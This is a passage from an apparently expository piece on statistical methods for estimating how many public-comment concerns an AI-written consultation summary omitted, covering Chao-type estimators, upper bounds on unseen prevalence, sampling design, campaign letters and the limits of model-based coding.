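*Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability* (Chao, 1987) tested the method on populations of known size. In one experiment, researchers put 135 wild rabbits in an enclosure and set traps for 18 nights. They caught 76 different rabbits, 43 exactly once and 16 exactly twice, and the formula gives an estimated total of 134.

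Chao also estimated the number of taxis in Edinburgh, which was known to be 420, from 14 sets of sightings. The estimates averaged about 400 but ranged from 253 to 691. Five of them were above the true number, but the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval never was. An auditor who wants to state a minimum with confidence should therefore report that lower limit as well as the estimate.

Long submissions also add uncertainty here, as they do for the missing mass, because the variance formula assumes that concerns appear independently. If ten of the 21 missed singletons came from one submission, dropping it would cut the floor from 27.5 to 7.5. Eriksson raises the same objection to earlier work on this kind of data. In Eriksson's extreme example, all animals live in one cave, so researchers will find either all of them or none, and no method can predict the result. An auditor can at least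 recalculate the floor without the longest comments and report both figures.

### Estimators that try to go beyond the floor

Other methods aim for the number of concerns itself. Each needs some assumption about concerns that nobody has seen.

The jackknife asks how much shorter the list would be if the auditor had read one comment fewer. Burnham and Overton introduced it for animal populations in 1978, in *Estimation of the size of a closed population*. Removing a random comment takes $Q_1/T$ concerns off the list on average. If the number of concerns still missing from the list is proportional to $1/T$, so that doubling the sample halves it, then the number of undiscovered concerns is

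$$\frac{T-1}{T}\,Q_1$$

This gives 21 undiscovered missed concerns, fewer than the Chao bound. A second-order version, which allows a more complicated relationship and also uses the doubletons, gives 34.

The jackknife varies less from sample to sample than the Chao bound, but that stability can be misleading. On the taxi data, its estimates averaged about 285, and only one of its 14 confidence intervals contained the true number. It can also overestimate, because the shortfall need not shrink at the assumed rate.

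Chao and Lee took a different approach in 1992. They divided the number found by the sample coverage and added a correction for unevenness in how common the concerns are. In the version that Gotelli and Colwell give for presence-absence data, which makes this correction using only species found in ten or fewer samples, the total number of missed concerns is

$$\frac{S}{C}+\frac{Q_1}{C}\,\gamma^2$$

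when all of them are that rare. Here $S$ is the number found, $C$ is their coverage, and $\gamma$ is the coefficient of variation, meaning the standard deviation of the concerns' prevalences divided by the average.

The 40 missed concerns have 77 mentions, 21 of them from singletons, so their coverage is about 73% and the first term is 55. The correction depends on how 40 mentions are divided among the 11 concerns that appear more than twice. If each has three or four mentions, the correction adds about 5. If one has ten and the others have three each, it adds about 16. The total is around 60 in the first case, below the Chao floor, and around 71 in the second, above it. This method uses more of the data than the Chao bound does, but the auditor has to estimate the unevenness mostly from concerns that were common enough to find.

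A third option is to assume a shape for the whole distribution. In the Gamma-Poisson model, the number of times each concern appears follows a Poisson distribution, and the average rates vary across concerns according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves. Chiu (2023), in *A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model*, shows that the expected number of unseen species is then

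$$\frac{E[Q_1]^2}{2\,E[Q_2]}\left(1+\frac1\alpha\right)$$

This is essentially the Chao bound times a multiplier that depends on the shape parameter $\alpha$. When species are about equally common, $\alpha$ is large and the multiplier is close to 1. The multiplier is 2 when $\alpha$ is 1, and 11 when $\alpha$ is 0.1.

The auditor can estimate $\alpha$ by adding $Q_3$, the number of concerns that appear in exactly three comments:

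$$\hat\alpha=\frac{4Q_2^2-3Q_1Q_3}{3Q_1Q_3-2Q_2^2}$$

This formula is very sensitive to small changes in the counts. Given the 77 mentions, at least four of the missed concerns must have exactly three mentions each. If four do, $\alpha$ is about 0.03 and the model gives about 880 undiscovered missed concerns. With one singleton fewer, it gives about 200. If five or more concerns have three mentions, $\alpha$ is negative and the model gives no estimate.

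Chiu therefore proposes a more stable version that caps the multiplier at 1.5. For the invented audit, it gives about 41 undiscovered missed concerns, whether the number of concerns with three mentions is four or higher.

Chiu compared several estimators on simulated communities of 1,000 species. When all species were equally common, a sample of 1,000 individuals contained 633 species on average, and Chao1 averaged 1,006. In the most uneven community, a sample of the same size contained only 389 species. Chao1 averaged 786, the jackknife 629 and Chiu's estimator 944. The 95% intervals contained the true number in 31% of samples for Chao1, none for the jackknife and 94% for Chiu's estimator. But with 8,000 individuals, the jackknife overestimated the total, averaging 1,081.

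These results suggest that Chiu's estimate is a sensible second figure to report, but the simulated species were not extremely rare. Even the rarest species in the most uneven community had about a one-in-six chance of appearing in the smallest sample, whereas a concern that only one commenter raises has a 4% chance of appearing in the audit. Because the multiplier cannot exceed 1.5, the estimate would also fall far short of the 316 undiscovered concerns in the uneven corpus.

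### Why there is no general ceiling

A better formula would not solve this problem. I. J. Good thought it was usually impossible to estimate the number of species, rather than just a lower bound on it, because there could nearly always be a very large number of extremely rare species. Bunge and Fitzpatrick (1993) reviewed more than 120 references in *Estimating the Number of Species* and reached much the same conclusion.

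Suppose the comments came from an endless stream instead of a finite corpus, and a million new concerns were added, each appearing in one out of every ten billion comments. A sample of 400 comments would have only about a 4% chance of containing any of them, so the auditor's data would almost certainly look the same as before, despite the million additional concerns.

*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) showed that several statistical questions are lopsided in this way. For example, a large enough sample can show with 95% confidence that a distribution has at least three peaks, but it can never show that there are at most three, because a further peak could be too small to detect. Donoho therefore considers every distribution that is reasonably compatible with the data and reports the smallest number of peaks among them.

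Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the Number of Classes*, proved the corresponding result for unseen species, with no restriction on how common the species may be. They worked mainly with the ratio of unseen to seen species. If a method's upper limit for this ratio is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution, then that limit must be infinite at least 95% of the time. If a method always gives a finite interval, then for some distributions the interval has almost no chance of containing the true ratio.

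Their result for the number of species is slightly weaker, because the number found gives a little information about the total. It still rules out a useful general method. If the true number of missed concerns in the invented audit were exactly the floor of 67, a valid 95% upper limit would have to be infinite at least about 73% of the time. A higher true number would raise that minimum.

Lower limits exist, but they can be well below the Chao bound. Mao and Lindsay used data in which researchers had identified 1,825 active genes from 2,586 fragments of genetic material. The Chao bound adds about 4,060 unseen genes, while a 95% lower limit that holds for any distribution, based on Donoho's approach, adds about 2,570.

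Two populations of different sizes can produce the same data. *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes* (Mao, 2008) discusses an example with four rounds of trapping. In one population, three-quarters of the animals have a 25% chance of being caught in each round and the rest have a 75% chance. In the other, the chances vary continuously and can be arbitrarily close to zero. Among the animals caught at least once, the proportions caught once, twice, three times and four times are the same in both populations. Yet for every 100 animals caught, the first population has about 31 that were never caught and the second has about 97. Catching more animals in the same four rounds would not help tell the populations apart.

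A real corpus is finite, and a concern has to appear in at least one comment, so no concern in a corpus of 10,000 comments can have a prevalence below 0.01%. In 1949 the statistician Leo Goodman found an estimator for finite populations that is exactly right on average, provided the sample is at least as large as the largest class. Bunge and Fitzpatrick report that its variance is often too large for it to be usable, and that the estimate can even be negative. For the invented audit, suppose that four missed concerns appear in three comments each and seven appear in four comments each. Goodman's formula then starts with the 40 concerns already found, adds 504, subtracts 4,620, adds about 55,700 and subtracts about 2.4 million, which gives an estimate of roughly minus 2.3 million missed concerns.

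A cruder calculation gives an upper limit, because there cannot be more undiscovered missed concerns than mentions of them in the 9,600 unread comments. The leave-one-out estimate is about 500 such mentions, with a 95% upper confidence limit of about 740 if mentions are independent. Adding the 40 missed concerns already found gives an upper limit of about 780 in total, compared with a lower confidence limit of 51.

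Mao gives a similar example from public health. If researchers have identified 20,000 people in Los Angeles who inject drugs, the true number is between 20,000 and the city's population. That upper bound doesn't help officials, but learning that there are at least 30,000 could. In an audit, the upper bound also rises with the size of the corpus. If the same 400 comments had come from a corpus of a million, the lower bound would barely change, but the upper bound would be more than 77,000 missed concerns.

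## An upper bound on how common an undiscovered concern can be

In the invented audit, the summary missed between 51 and about 780 concerns, a range too wide to help an official much. The auditor can be far more precise about how common an undiscovered concern could be.

The missing mass is roughly 600 mentions in the corpus. These could all belong to a single concern, so an undiscovered concern can appear in at most about 600 of the 10,000 comments. The real limit must be well below 600, because a random sample of 400 comments has almost no chance of missing a concern that common.

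### The rule of three

Suppose that before reading any comments, the auditor picks one concern, such as the loss of a rural bus service. If a fraction $\pi$ of comments raise it, the chance that none of the 400 sampled comments does is $(1-\pi)^{400}$, which falls to 5% when $\pi$ is about 0.75%. So if the concern doesn't appear in the sample, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 75 of the 10,000 comments raise it.

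For $n$ comments the limit is roughly $3/n$, so statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For example, fifty operations without a death are still compatible with a death rate as high as 6%.

The rule fails if the auditor applies it to whichever concerns are missing from the sample. Suppose the corpus contains 200 concerns, each raised by 105 comments (1.05%). The sample has only a 1.5% chance of missing any particular one, but it will miss about three of the 200 on average. There is about a 95% chance that it will miss at least one, in which case an auditor would be wrong to claim that every undiscovered concern has a prevalence below 0.75%.

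### A ceiling for all concerns at once

A concern with prevalence $u$ escapes a sample of $n$ comments with probability at most $e^{-nu}$. If the corpus contains at most $M$ concerns, the chance that any concern at least that common escapes is at most $Me^{-nu}$. Setting this equal to an acceptable error rate $a$ gives the ceiling

$$u = \frac{\ln(M/a)}{n}$$

With 400 comments, a 5% error rate and at most 200 concerns, the ceiling is 2.1%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that no undiscovered concern appears in more than about 207 of the 10,000 comments.

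The auditor doesn't know $M$, but overestimating it raises the ceiling only slightly because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of $M$. There can't be more concerns than mentions, and the sample's average of 2.25 mentions per comment suggests about 22,500 mentions in the corpus. Setting $M$ at 50,000, more than twice that, raises the ceiling only to 3.5%, and each doubling of $M$ adds 0.17 percentage points. The possibility of huge numbers of very rare concerns makes it impossible to put a useful upper limit on the count, but it barely affects this ceiling.

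$M$ must include both the concerns the auditor found and those still undiscovered. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, warn against correcting only for the unseen ones. In the example with 200 concerns, if three escaped and the auditor somehow knew this and set $M$ to 3, the ceiling would be 1.02%, just below the true prevalence of 1.05%. Setting $M$ to the number that escaped would make the ceiling too low whenever one, two or three concerns escaped, which would happen about 61% of the time if the concerns appeared independently.

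An auditor can also plan a sample by solving the formula for the number of comments. The table gives the number needed for 95% confidence that no undiscovered concern exceeds a chosen prevalence.

| Prevalence to rule out | One concern named in advance | At most 200 concerns | At most 50,000 concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 60 | 166 | 277 |
| Above 2% | 150 | 415 | 691 |
| Above 1% | 300 | 830 | 1,382 |
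| Above 0.5% | 600 | 1,659 | 2,764 |

The Department for Transport's figure of 120 responses for 15 themes is close to the 114 that this formula gives for a prevalence of 5% and $M = 15$. But officials already expect to find those 15 themes. Reading 277 responses would cover any theme with at least 5% prevalence, including ones nobody had thought of, as long as there were no more than 50,000 themes in all.

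### Doing without a limit on the number of concerns

Colombi and colleagues study the same quantity, which they call the maximum unseen probability. In their model, each category has a fixed prevalence and is either present or absent in each sampled unit, independently of the other categories. In an audit, the units are comments and the categories are concerns.

Their first improvement applies when $M$ is known. It replaces $M$ with an effective number of concerns calculated from the sample, where an unseen concern counts as 1 and a concern found in half the comments counts as less than 0.02. This lowers the ceiling when most concerns are common. In the invented audit, most of the possible concerns are unseen or rare even with $M$ at 200, so the ceiling would stay at about 2.1%.

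Colombi and colleagues then remove the limit on $M$ and prove that, without it, no useful upper bound can depend on the sample size and error rate alone. A sample of 400 comments has only a 1 in $2^{400}$ chance of missing a concern that appears in half of all comments, but if there were enough such concerns, the sample would miss some.

But the comments would have to be implausibly long, and the auditor can see that they aren't. If comments raise $S$ concerns on average, at most $S/u$ concerns can have a prevalence of $u$ or more. With an average of 2.25, at most 112 concerns can each appear in at least 2% of comments. There may be any number of rarer concerns, but they don't violate a 2% upper bound because each appears in less than 2% of comments.

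The data-dependent bound uses this fact. It starts with a cautious upper estimate of $S$, written $S^*$, based on the average in the sample. For any power $r$ of at least 1, the largest undiscovered prevalence can't exceed the $r$th root of the sum of all the undiscovered prevalences raised to the power $r$. The expected value of that sum is at most $S$ times the largest possible value of $x^{r-1}(1-x)^n$. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds its average divided by $a$ with probability at most $a$. Together these give the ceiling

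$$\left(\frac{S^*}{a}\,x^{r-1}(1-x)^n\right)^{1/r}$$

where $x=(r-1)/(n+r-1)$, which gives that largest value, and $r$ is set to $\ln(S^*/a)+\ln n-\ln\ln n$. (A tiny part of the error rate goes towards the chance that $S^*$ is too low.) For the invented audit, $S^*$ is about 2.6, $r$ is about 8 and the ceiling is 2.0%. This is slightly lower than the ceiling for 200 concerns, even though the auditor no longer has to assume any limit on their number.

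Concerns often appear together in real comments, which violates the independence assumption. The simple ceiling $\ln(M/a)/n$ still holds, because the chances of missing each concern add up to at most $Me^{-nu}$ however the concerns are related. The estimate $S^*$ does depend on independence, since a few very long submissions make the average less certain. But the effect is small, and the ceiling would be about 2.1% even if the true average were five concerns per comment.

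This approach grew out of *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022). That paper covers multinomial sampling, where each observation belongs to exactly one category. The shares add up to 1, so $S$ is 1 and a ceiling can depend on the sample size alone. An auditor could use this ceiling by recording only the main concern of each comment. With 400 comments, the ceiling would be 1.75%, but it would apply only to the share of comments whose main concern is the undiscovered one.

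Painsky gives an example from New Zealand, where Māori women and girls under 30 had 58 new cases of cancer in 2006. The health ministry distinguished 75 types of cancer, and only 37 of them appeared. The rule of three, corrected for 75 types, gives an upper bound of 12.6% of cases for any absent type. Painsky's bound is about 8.9% and can be calculated without knowing the number of types.

A ceiling of this kind can be lowered very little. If there were 58 equally common categories, a sample of 400 would miss at least one of them slightly more than 5% of the time. Any fixed ceiling that is right 95% of the time for every distribution must therefore be higher than 1/58, or 1.72%.

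An upper bound can be informative even when the total number of categories can't be estimated. Colombi and colleagues applied their method to mutations in tumours. In four types of cancer, the number of distinct mutations was still rising almost linearly as they added patients, so the total could have been enormous. But their upper bounds on how common any unseen mutation could be were all below 5% of patients, and close to 1% for breast cancer.

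These ceilings must hold for the worst possible distribution, so they are usually higher than necessary. In *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) tried to lower them by fitting a flexible statistical model to the data. In simulations of presence-absence data, the worst-case ceilings were 2.0 to 6.1 times as high as the ceiling someone could have given if they knew the true prevalences. The model-based ceilings were 1.2 to 4.4 times as high, and they held in at least 96% of simulated datasets.

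The gain was smaller on real data from an investigation of the 'Ndrangheta, an Italian mafia organisation. Police had identified 118 members at 47 meetings. The upper bound on any unidentified member's attendance rate was 14.9% with the worst-case method and 12.3% with the best model. An auditor would probably do better to keep the worst-case bound and read a few more comments, because the model adds assumptions about concerns nobody has seen.

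### When to stop reading

The auditor can also use the ceiling to decide when to stop sampling. They choose the lowest prevalence that would matter, keep drawing random comments, and stop when the ceiling falls to that level. For a target of 1%, they could stop after about 850 comments using the data-dependent ceiling, if comments continued to average 2.25 mentions each, compared with 1,382 using the simple formula with $M$ at 50,000.

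Colombi and colleagues compared this approach with a rule from ecology that stops sampling when estimated sample coverage passes 99%. They simulated communities of 1,500 species and counted an error whenever sampling stopped before every species with a prevalence of at least 0.5% was found. Their own rule made errors in at most 0.5% of simulations, whether or not $M$ was known.

The coverage rule made errors in 97% to 100% of simulations in three of the four types of community. In one of these, all 1,500 species had a prevalence of 0.6%, so 99% coverage leaves about 15 species undiscovered, all above the threshold. In the fourth type, which had a long tail of rare species, the coverage rule made no errors but took far more samples than necessary.

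To imitate DNA sequencing errors, the researchers also replaced up to 1 in 200 recorded sightings in their simulations with made-up species that each appeared only once. A coder who gives an oddly worded comment its own label would have the same effect in an audit. These spurious singletons lower the estimated coverage. If they make up 1% of all sightings, estimated coverage may never reach 99%, however long sampling continues. They hardly affect the ceiling, because replacing one label with another changes neither the number of comments nor the number of mentions.

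Checking the ceiling after every comment could be a problem, because each check is another chance to stop when the ceiling is wrong. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) raise this issue in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, for developers who keep testing an AI system until new kinds of failure become unlikely. They describe the bound by Colombi and colleagues as valid at any stopping time, but the proofs of that bound cover only a sample size fixed in advance. The low error rates in the simulations suggest that this difference matters little in practice.

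The simple ceiling $\ln(M/a)/n$ avoids the problem if the auditor sets $M$ in advance. A concern can violate the ceiling only if it is still undiscovered when the ceiling first drops below its prevalence. Later checks add no risk, because by then either the auditor has found the concern or the error has already occurred.

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, use a similar argument without any limit on the number of categories. They ask a language model the same question repeatedly and want to stop once they are confident which answer is the most common, so they have to rule out a more common answer that hasn't appeared yet. Their argument also works for an audit if the auditor sets a limit on $S$ in advance. The ceiling is then the smallest $u$ for which

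$$\frac{S(1-u)^n}{u} \le a$$

If the true average is no more than three mentions per comment, the upper bound is 2.0% after 400 comments and falls to 1% after about 870. The auditor can check the bound as often as they like.

### Concerns the coders overlook, and concerns that matter

All of these ceilings depend on coders recognising a concern whenever they read it. If they recognise a concern in only 80% of the comments that raise it, the 2.1% ceiling applies to the comments in which they would notice it, and the ceiling on its true prevalence is 2.1% divided by 0.8, or 2.6%. If they recognise it half the time, the ceiling is 4.1%.

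If coders never recognise a concern, there is no upper bound on how common it can be. Coders without legal training might read hundreds of comments about a defect in a draft regulation and record them all as general opposition. Li and colleagues face the same problem when software labels the failures in their tests, and their guarantee requires every real failure to have some minimum chance of being checked against the correct label. A high average recognition rate is not enough, because coders could recognise every familiar concern and still always miss an unfamiliar one. A second reader can help estimate how much the first overlooks.

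The ceiling also doesn't account for how important each concern is. A single pharmacist's warning that a proposed dose is dangerous could matter more to the final decision than 200 comments about cost. A sample of 400 comments would almost certainly miss it, and the auditor would have to read 9,500 of the 10,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

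## Drawing the audit sample

The estimates so far assume that the auditor draws 400 comments at random and that coders are equally likely to record a concern whether or not the summary states it. Both conditions are easier to meet if the auditor first freezes the summary, then defines the population, draws the comments, has them coded by people who have not seen the summary, and only then compares the coded concerns with the summary.

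### The order of the work

The auditor first saves the exact text of the summary that officials used, because a language model may write a different one each time it runs. The lower bound on missed concerns also doesn't hold if officials revise the summary after seeing the sample. At this stage the auditor sets the sample size and the coding rules, because an auditor who chooses them after seeing results can push the figures up or down.

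The list of comments to sample from should match the corpus the model received. A concern's prevalence is a fraction of that list, and the sample can't be used to estimate what comments outside it contain. Attachments are a common problem. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulation from 2016 to 2026. On regulations.gov, the main federal portal, only about 71% of comments had text that its software could use, and at one agency only 43% did. Most of the others were stubs or attachments with no readable text. If a summarising model skips such comments, the concerns in them never reach it. The auditor should compare the number of comments the agency received with the number the model was given, and report any gap separately.

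The auditor can draw the sample by having a computer shuffle the full list of comments, then reading from the top. Every comment then has the same chance of selection, which the formulas require, and the auditor can extend the sample by reading further down. Taking the first 400 comments to arrive would not work, because early commenters may differ from late ones. The auditor also has to code every comment in the sample, because replacing handwritten letters with easier ones would exclude the concerns of people who write by hand.

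Coders should not see the summary, because they could then look mainly for the concerns it includes. Suppose they notice every mention of a captured concern but overlook one in five mentions of missed concerns. The 77 missed mentions in the invented audit would fall to about 62, and the omitted share would fall from 8.6% to 7.0%. Coders who hope to find fault with the model could instead inflate the omitted share by dividing missed points more finely than captured ones.

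It helps if coders copy out the words behind each mention so that someone else can check it. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*. They coded 111 research papers in depth and backed their positive findings with 729 verbatim quotations.

The last step is matching, in which someone decides which of the 62 concerns on the finished list the summary states. Because the list is already final, a wrong decision can move a concern between captured and missed but can't change the total number of singletons and doubletons. It can still distort the omitted share. For example, wrongly marking a concern with 50 mentions as missed raises the share from 8.6% to 14.1%.

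### The comment as the unit

The auditor samples comments rather than individual mentions of concerns because no list of mentions exists until someone has read the comments. Ecologists are in the same position. Chao and Colwell stress that in this kind of data, researchers choose the traps or plots at random, not the individual animals or plants found there.

The auditor could draw paragraphs instead of whole comments, but a long submission would then be more likely to be selected than a short one, and two paragraphs by the same author could look like independent support for a concern. When a consultation asks several questions, all of one respondent's answers should count as one comment, so that repeating a point doesn't reduce the lower bound on missed concerns.

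If a fraction $p$ of comments raise a concern, the chance that a sample of $n$ comments includes it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A sample of 400 comments has an 87% chance of including a concern raised in 0.5% of comments and a 33% chance of including one raised in 0.1%. Reading 1,600 comments would increase the 33% chance to about 80%, but the chance of finding a concern with a single supporter would increase only from 4% to 16%.

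Even large random surveys can miss species known to be present. *Capitalising on Opportunistic Data for Monitoring Species Relative Abundances* (2014) cites a survey of 550 random plots in the Swiss Alps that did not find *Eryngium alpinum*, a rare but easily spotted plant that other records place in the area. That is unsurprising if the plant grows in fewer than about 1 in 200 plots.

After a first sample, an auditor can use a method that Chao and Colwell describe to estimate how much more reading would help. If the floor of 27.5 undiscovered missed concerns were the true number, reading about 360 more comments would find half of them. It would take about 3,100 more before no missed concern in the sample was a singleton. The true number is probably higher, so finding half or all of them would take longer.

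### Correcting for comments that can't come up twice

The usual Chao bound assumes that the auditor puts each comment back after reading it, so the same comment could come up again. A concern raised by one person could then become a doubleton. In a real audit this can't happen, so there are fewer doubletons than the formula expects and the bound is too high. Chao and Colwell give a version that allows for this. If the auditor has read a fraction $q$ of the corpus, the number of undiscovered concerns is at least

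$$\frac{Q_1^2}{\frac{T}{T-1}\,2Q_2+\frac{q}{1-q}\,Q_1}$$

The second term in the denominator makes up for the doubletons that repeat draws would have produced. In the invented audit, $q$ is 4%, so $q/(1-q)$ is 1/24. For the missed concerns, with 21 singletons and 8 doubletons, this gives

$$\frac{441}{16.04+0.875}\approx 26.1$$

By this estimate, the summary therefore missed about 66 concerns at least, while the usual formula gives 67. Chao and Colwell's variance formula for this version gives a standard error of 15, and the one-sided 95% lower limit is still about 51.

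The correction matters more when the auditor has read much of the corpus. If the same counts had come from a corpus of 800 comments, the floor would be about 12 undiscovered missed concerns instead of 27.5. With 500 comments, it would be about 4, and it falls to zero when the auditor has read everything.

The corrected formula also gives a sensible answer when every concern has only one supporter. The sample then contains no doubletons, and the formula gives 24 undiscovered concerns for every singleton. This is right on average, because a 4% sample finds one in 25 of these concerns.

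### Reading some groups more closely

A simple random sample consists mostly of ordinary comments. An auditor may prefer to read more of the comments likely to raise unusual points, such as long submissions, comments from a small community, or texts that an embedding model places far from the rest. The auditor can do this with stratified sampling, which means dividing the corpus into groups and sampling randomly from each at different rates.

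Suppose software marks 1,000 of the 10,000 comments as unusual, and the auditor reads a random 200 of those and a random 200 of the other 9,000. If ten people share a concern and all their comments are in the unusual group, the chance of finding it is 89%, compared with about a third if the auditor had drawn 400 comments at random from the full set. If their comments are all in the ordinary group, the chance falls to 20%. Splitting the sample this way helps only if the software is good at picking out comments with rare concerns.

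Each comment then needs a weight, which is the size of its group divided by the number of comments read from it. Imagine that 200 of the 10,000 comments are long submissions from organisations. The auditor reads all 200, plus 400 of the other 9,800. The long submissions contain 1,600 mentions, of which 320 belong to missed concerns, and the 400 shorter comments contain 800 mentions, of which 56 do. Simply adding these up gives an omitted share of 15.7%. But each of the 400 stands for 24.5 comments, so the correct estimate is

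$$\frac{320+24.5\times 56}{1600+24.5\times 800}\approx 8.0\%$$

The missing mass needs weights for the same reason. Without them, it would describe an imaginary corpus with far too many long submissions.

Weights can't convert the number of concerns found into the number in the corpus, because the chance that an audit finds a concern depends on how many unread comments raise it and which groups those comments are in. Di Biase, Fattorini and Marcelli (2025) make the same point about plants in *A design-based view of species richness estimation in environmental surveys*. The chance that a survey includes a species depends on where all of its plants grow, including those nobody has seen.

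Raw singleton counts can be badly misleading here. Suppose the 600 comments contain 60 missed singletons and 20 missed doubletons. The usual Chao formula gives a lower bound of about 90 undiscovered missed concerns. But if 45 of the singletons come from the long submissions, they aren't evidence of undiscovered concerns, because the auditor has read every long submission. It's better to set aside every concern that appears in any long submission and apply the formula to the rest. If that leaves 15 singletons and 6 doubletons, the lower bound is about 19.

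Pooling the raw counts is safer when the auditor has read only a small part of each group. *A Richness Estimator Based on Integrated Data* (2023) shows that counts combined from samples collected in different ways no longer follow a binomial distribution, but the counts of rare species are still approximately Poisson. That is enough for the Chao bound to hold.

If the auditor has read a large part of some group, the correction for sampling without replacement has to be calculated by group, with each singleton adding its own group's $q/(1-q)$ to the denominator. For example, if the auditor had read half of the long submissions and found the same 60 singletons and 20 doubletons, the 45 singletons from long submissions would add 1 each. The other 15 would add about 0.04 each, and the floor would be about 42 instead of 90.

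### Going looking for omissions

An auditor who suspects that a summary ignores wheelchair users can search the corpus for comments that mention wheelchairs. Finding one that raises a concern missing from the summary proves the omission without any statistics. A random sample of 400 comments might not include that comment.

Botanists have long faced the same choice. Di Biase and colleagues describe an argument from 2002 that an experienced botanist who heads for unusual habitats will probably find more species than any random survey. Random plots can miss many species. Di Biase and colleagues studied a 50-hectare stretch of forest in Panama with 221,758 trees of 302 known species. Fifty random circles with a radius of 10 metres cover about 3% of the area, close to the 4% of the corpus in the invented audit. On average, the circles miss 31% of the species, and the Chao bound is still 22% below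 the true number.

But a targeted search can't supply the counts the estimators need. Someone looking for omissions will usually note a concern once and move on, so nearly every concern will look like a singleton. If a search found 30 missed concerns and recorded each once, the small-sample form of the Chao bound would give more than 400 undiscovered concerns. That number would be a result of how the person searched, so it couldn't be used to estimate how many concerns remain in the corpus.

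*Joining the Incompatible* (Chiarucci, Di Biase and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that combines an expert's species list with a random sample. The method takes the listed species as known and uses the sample only to estimate how many species are missing from the list. If the list is complete, the estimate is exactly right. Di Biase and colleagues later improved the method by using Lee and Chao's coverage-based estimator for the species not on the list.

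The Chao bound works in the same way. Suppose a search before the audit finds 30 missed concerns, and 12 of them are also among the 40 missed concerns in the random sample. The other 28 appear only in the sample. If 16 of these are singletons and 5 are doubletons, the bound adds about 24 undiscovered ones. The summary missed at least 30 + 28 + 24 = 82 concerns, compared with 66 from the sample alone.

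The auditor has to finish the search before reading the sample. If the auditor reads the sample first, then looks for concerns missing from it and finds 20, those 20 may be among the 26 that the floor already includes, so adding them could count them twice.

### Stopping when nothing new turns up

An auditor who stops after 20 comments in a row with no new concerns may stop too early, because such a run can easily happen by chance. At 400 comments, the invented audit is finding about one new concern for every 16 comments. If concerns appear independently, any given run of 20 has nearly a 30% chance of containing no new ones, even though at least 26 missed concerns remain undiscovered.

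This rule also biases the estimators. The leave-one-out argument behind the missing mass works only if the order of the comments doesn't matter. Under the stopping rule, the last 20 comments cannot contain any singletons, because a singleton there would have been a new concern and the auditor would have kept reading. If the rule stops an audit after 60 comments, a third of the sample cannot contain singletons, so the estimated missing mass and the floor will both tend to be too low.

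The auditor can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance, or by stopping when the upper bound on how common any undiscovered concern could be is low enough. If the auditor has already stopped because nothing new was turning up, they can take the counts from a fresh random sample of fixed size.

### Campaign letters

Organised campaigns can make a rare concern look common. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 comments are copies of one letter, which raises a concern that nobody else mentions. A random sample of 400 comments is almost certain to include that concern, because 20% of commenters share it. If the auditor instead samples 400 of the 8,001 distinct texts, the chance of including the letter is only 5%.

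Copied submissions can be counted by signatory or by distinct text, depending on what officials want to know. Counting signatories shows how many people the summary leaves out. Counting distinct texts is better for finding which arguments it leaves out, since copying an argument doesn't make it stronger. The auditor has to choose before drawing the sample and say which count each figure uses.

Near-identical comments are common in the DOCKET data. Spangher and colleagues grouped them with MinHash, a fast way of estimating how many short strings of text two documents share. In a snapshot of 10.79 million comments from regulations.gov, they found 7.94 million groups. Nearly 99% of the groups contained a single comment, but the 424 largest, with at least 1,000 comments each, held 20.3% of all comments. The largest had about 98,000 copies of a letter about national monuments. A separate 2017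 proceeding on net neutrality drew about 25 million submissions. Most came from campaigns, and some were automated or falsely attributed.

Copies also take up space in the sample. If 9,000 of 10,000 comments are the same letter, a random sample of 400 will contain only about 40 other comments. A concern that five of the other 1,000 commenters raise then has an 18% chance of appearing in the sample. If the auditor collapses the copies into one text before drawing the 400, the chance is 92%.

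An auditor can count both signatories and texts from the same reading. They read every mass letter once, then draw a random sample from the remaining comments. They weight each letter by its number of copies to count signatories, or by one to count texts.

Grouping comments can hide concerns that individual signers add. Spangher and colleagues extracted claims from representative comments in each group, so if a signer added a sentence about her own farm to a long form letter, their software could have missed it. An auditor can use software to compare each copy with the template and treat any added text as a separate comment.

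The opposite error occurs when a campaign rewrites its letter for each sender. MinHash then treats the versions as separate texts, and Spangher and colleagues expect their data to overcount distinct submissions for this reason. Coders will still recognise the same concerns in different words, so those concerns will still look common. Rewriting therefore exaggerates how many people reached a view independently, but it has little effect on the estimated number of undiscovered concerns.

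### Having a model code every comment

An auditor could avoid sampling by having a language model code the entire corpus, which is now cheap enough to do on a large scale. Spangher and colleagues used one model to extract 13.6 million claims from public comments and another to extract 676,000 provisions from nearly 40,000 proposed and final rules. Extracting the provisions cost $67.60.

Coding every comment removes the error that comes from reading only some of them, but not the model's own mistakes. A model can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, and adding more comments won't average it out. Spangher and colleagues used a model to judge whether an agency's response addressed a particular comment. It agreed with a human-built reference set only 67% of the time, because it tended to mark comments as unaddressed when the response took the opposite side. Agreement rose to 96% after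 they changed the prompt to explain that a response can address a comment it disagrees with. They could detect the problem only because they had human judgments for comparison.

One of the researchers reviewed 104 of the models' labels across eleven steps and judged 97 correct, 5 wrong and 2 too unclear to decide. But the reviewer could see each label, which may have made it easier to agree. None of the steps tested whether the model had extracted every claim in a comment, which an auditor looking for omissions most needs to know.

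If the same model writes the summary and codes the corpus, it may overlook the same concern both times, and the audit would not detect the omission. A model can also invent concerns. If it does so in one comment out of 200, the full corpus will have about 50 false concerns, most of them probably appearing only once. These would be hard to tell apart from real concerns that only one commenter raised.

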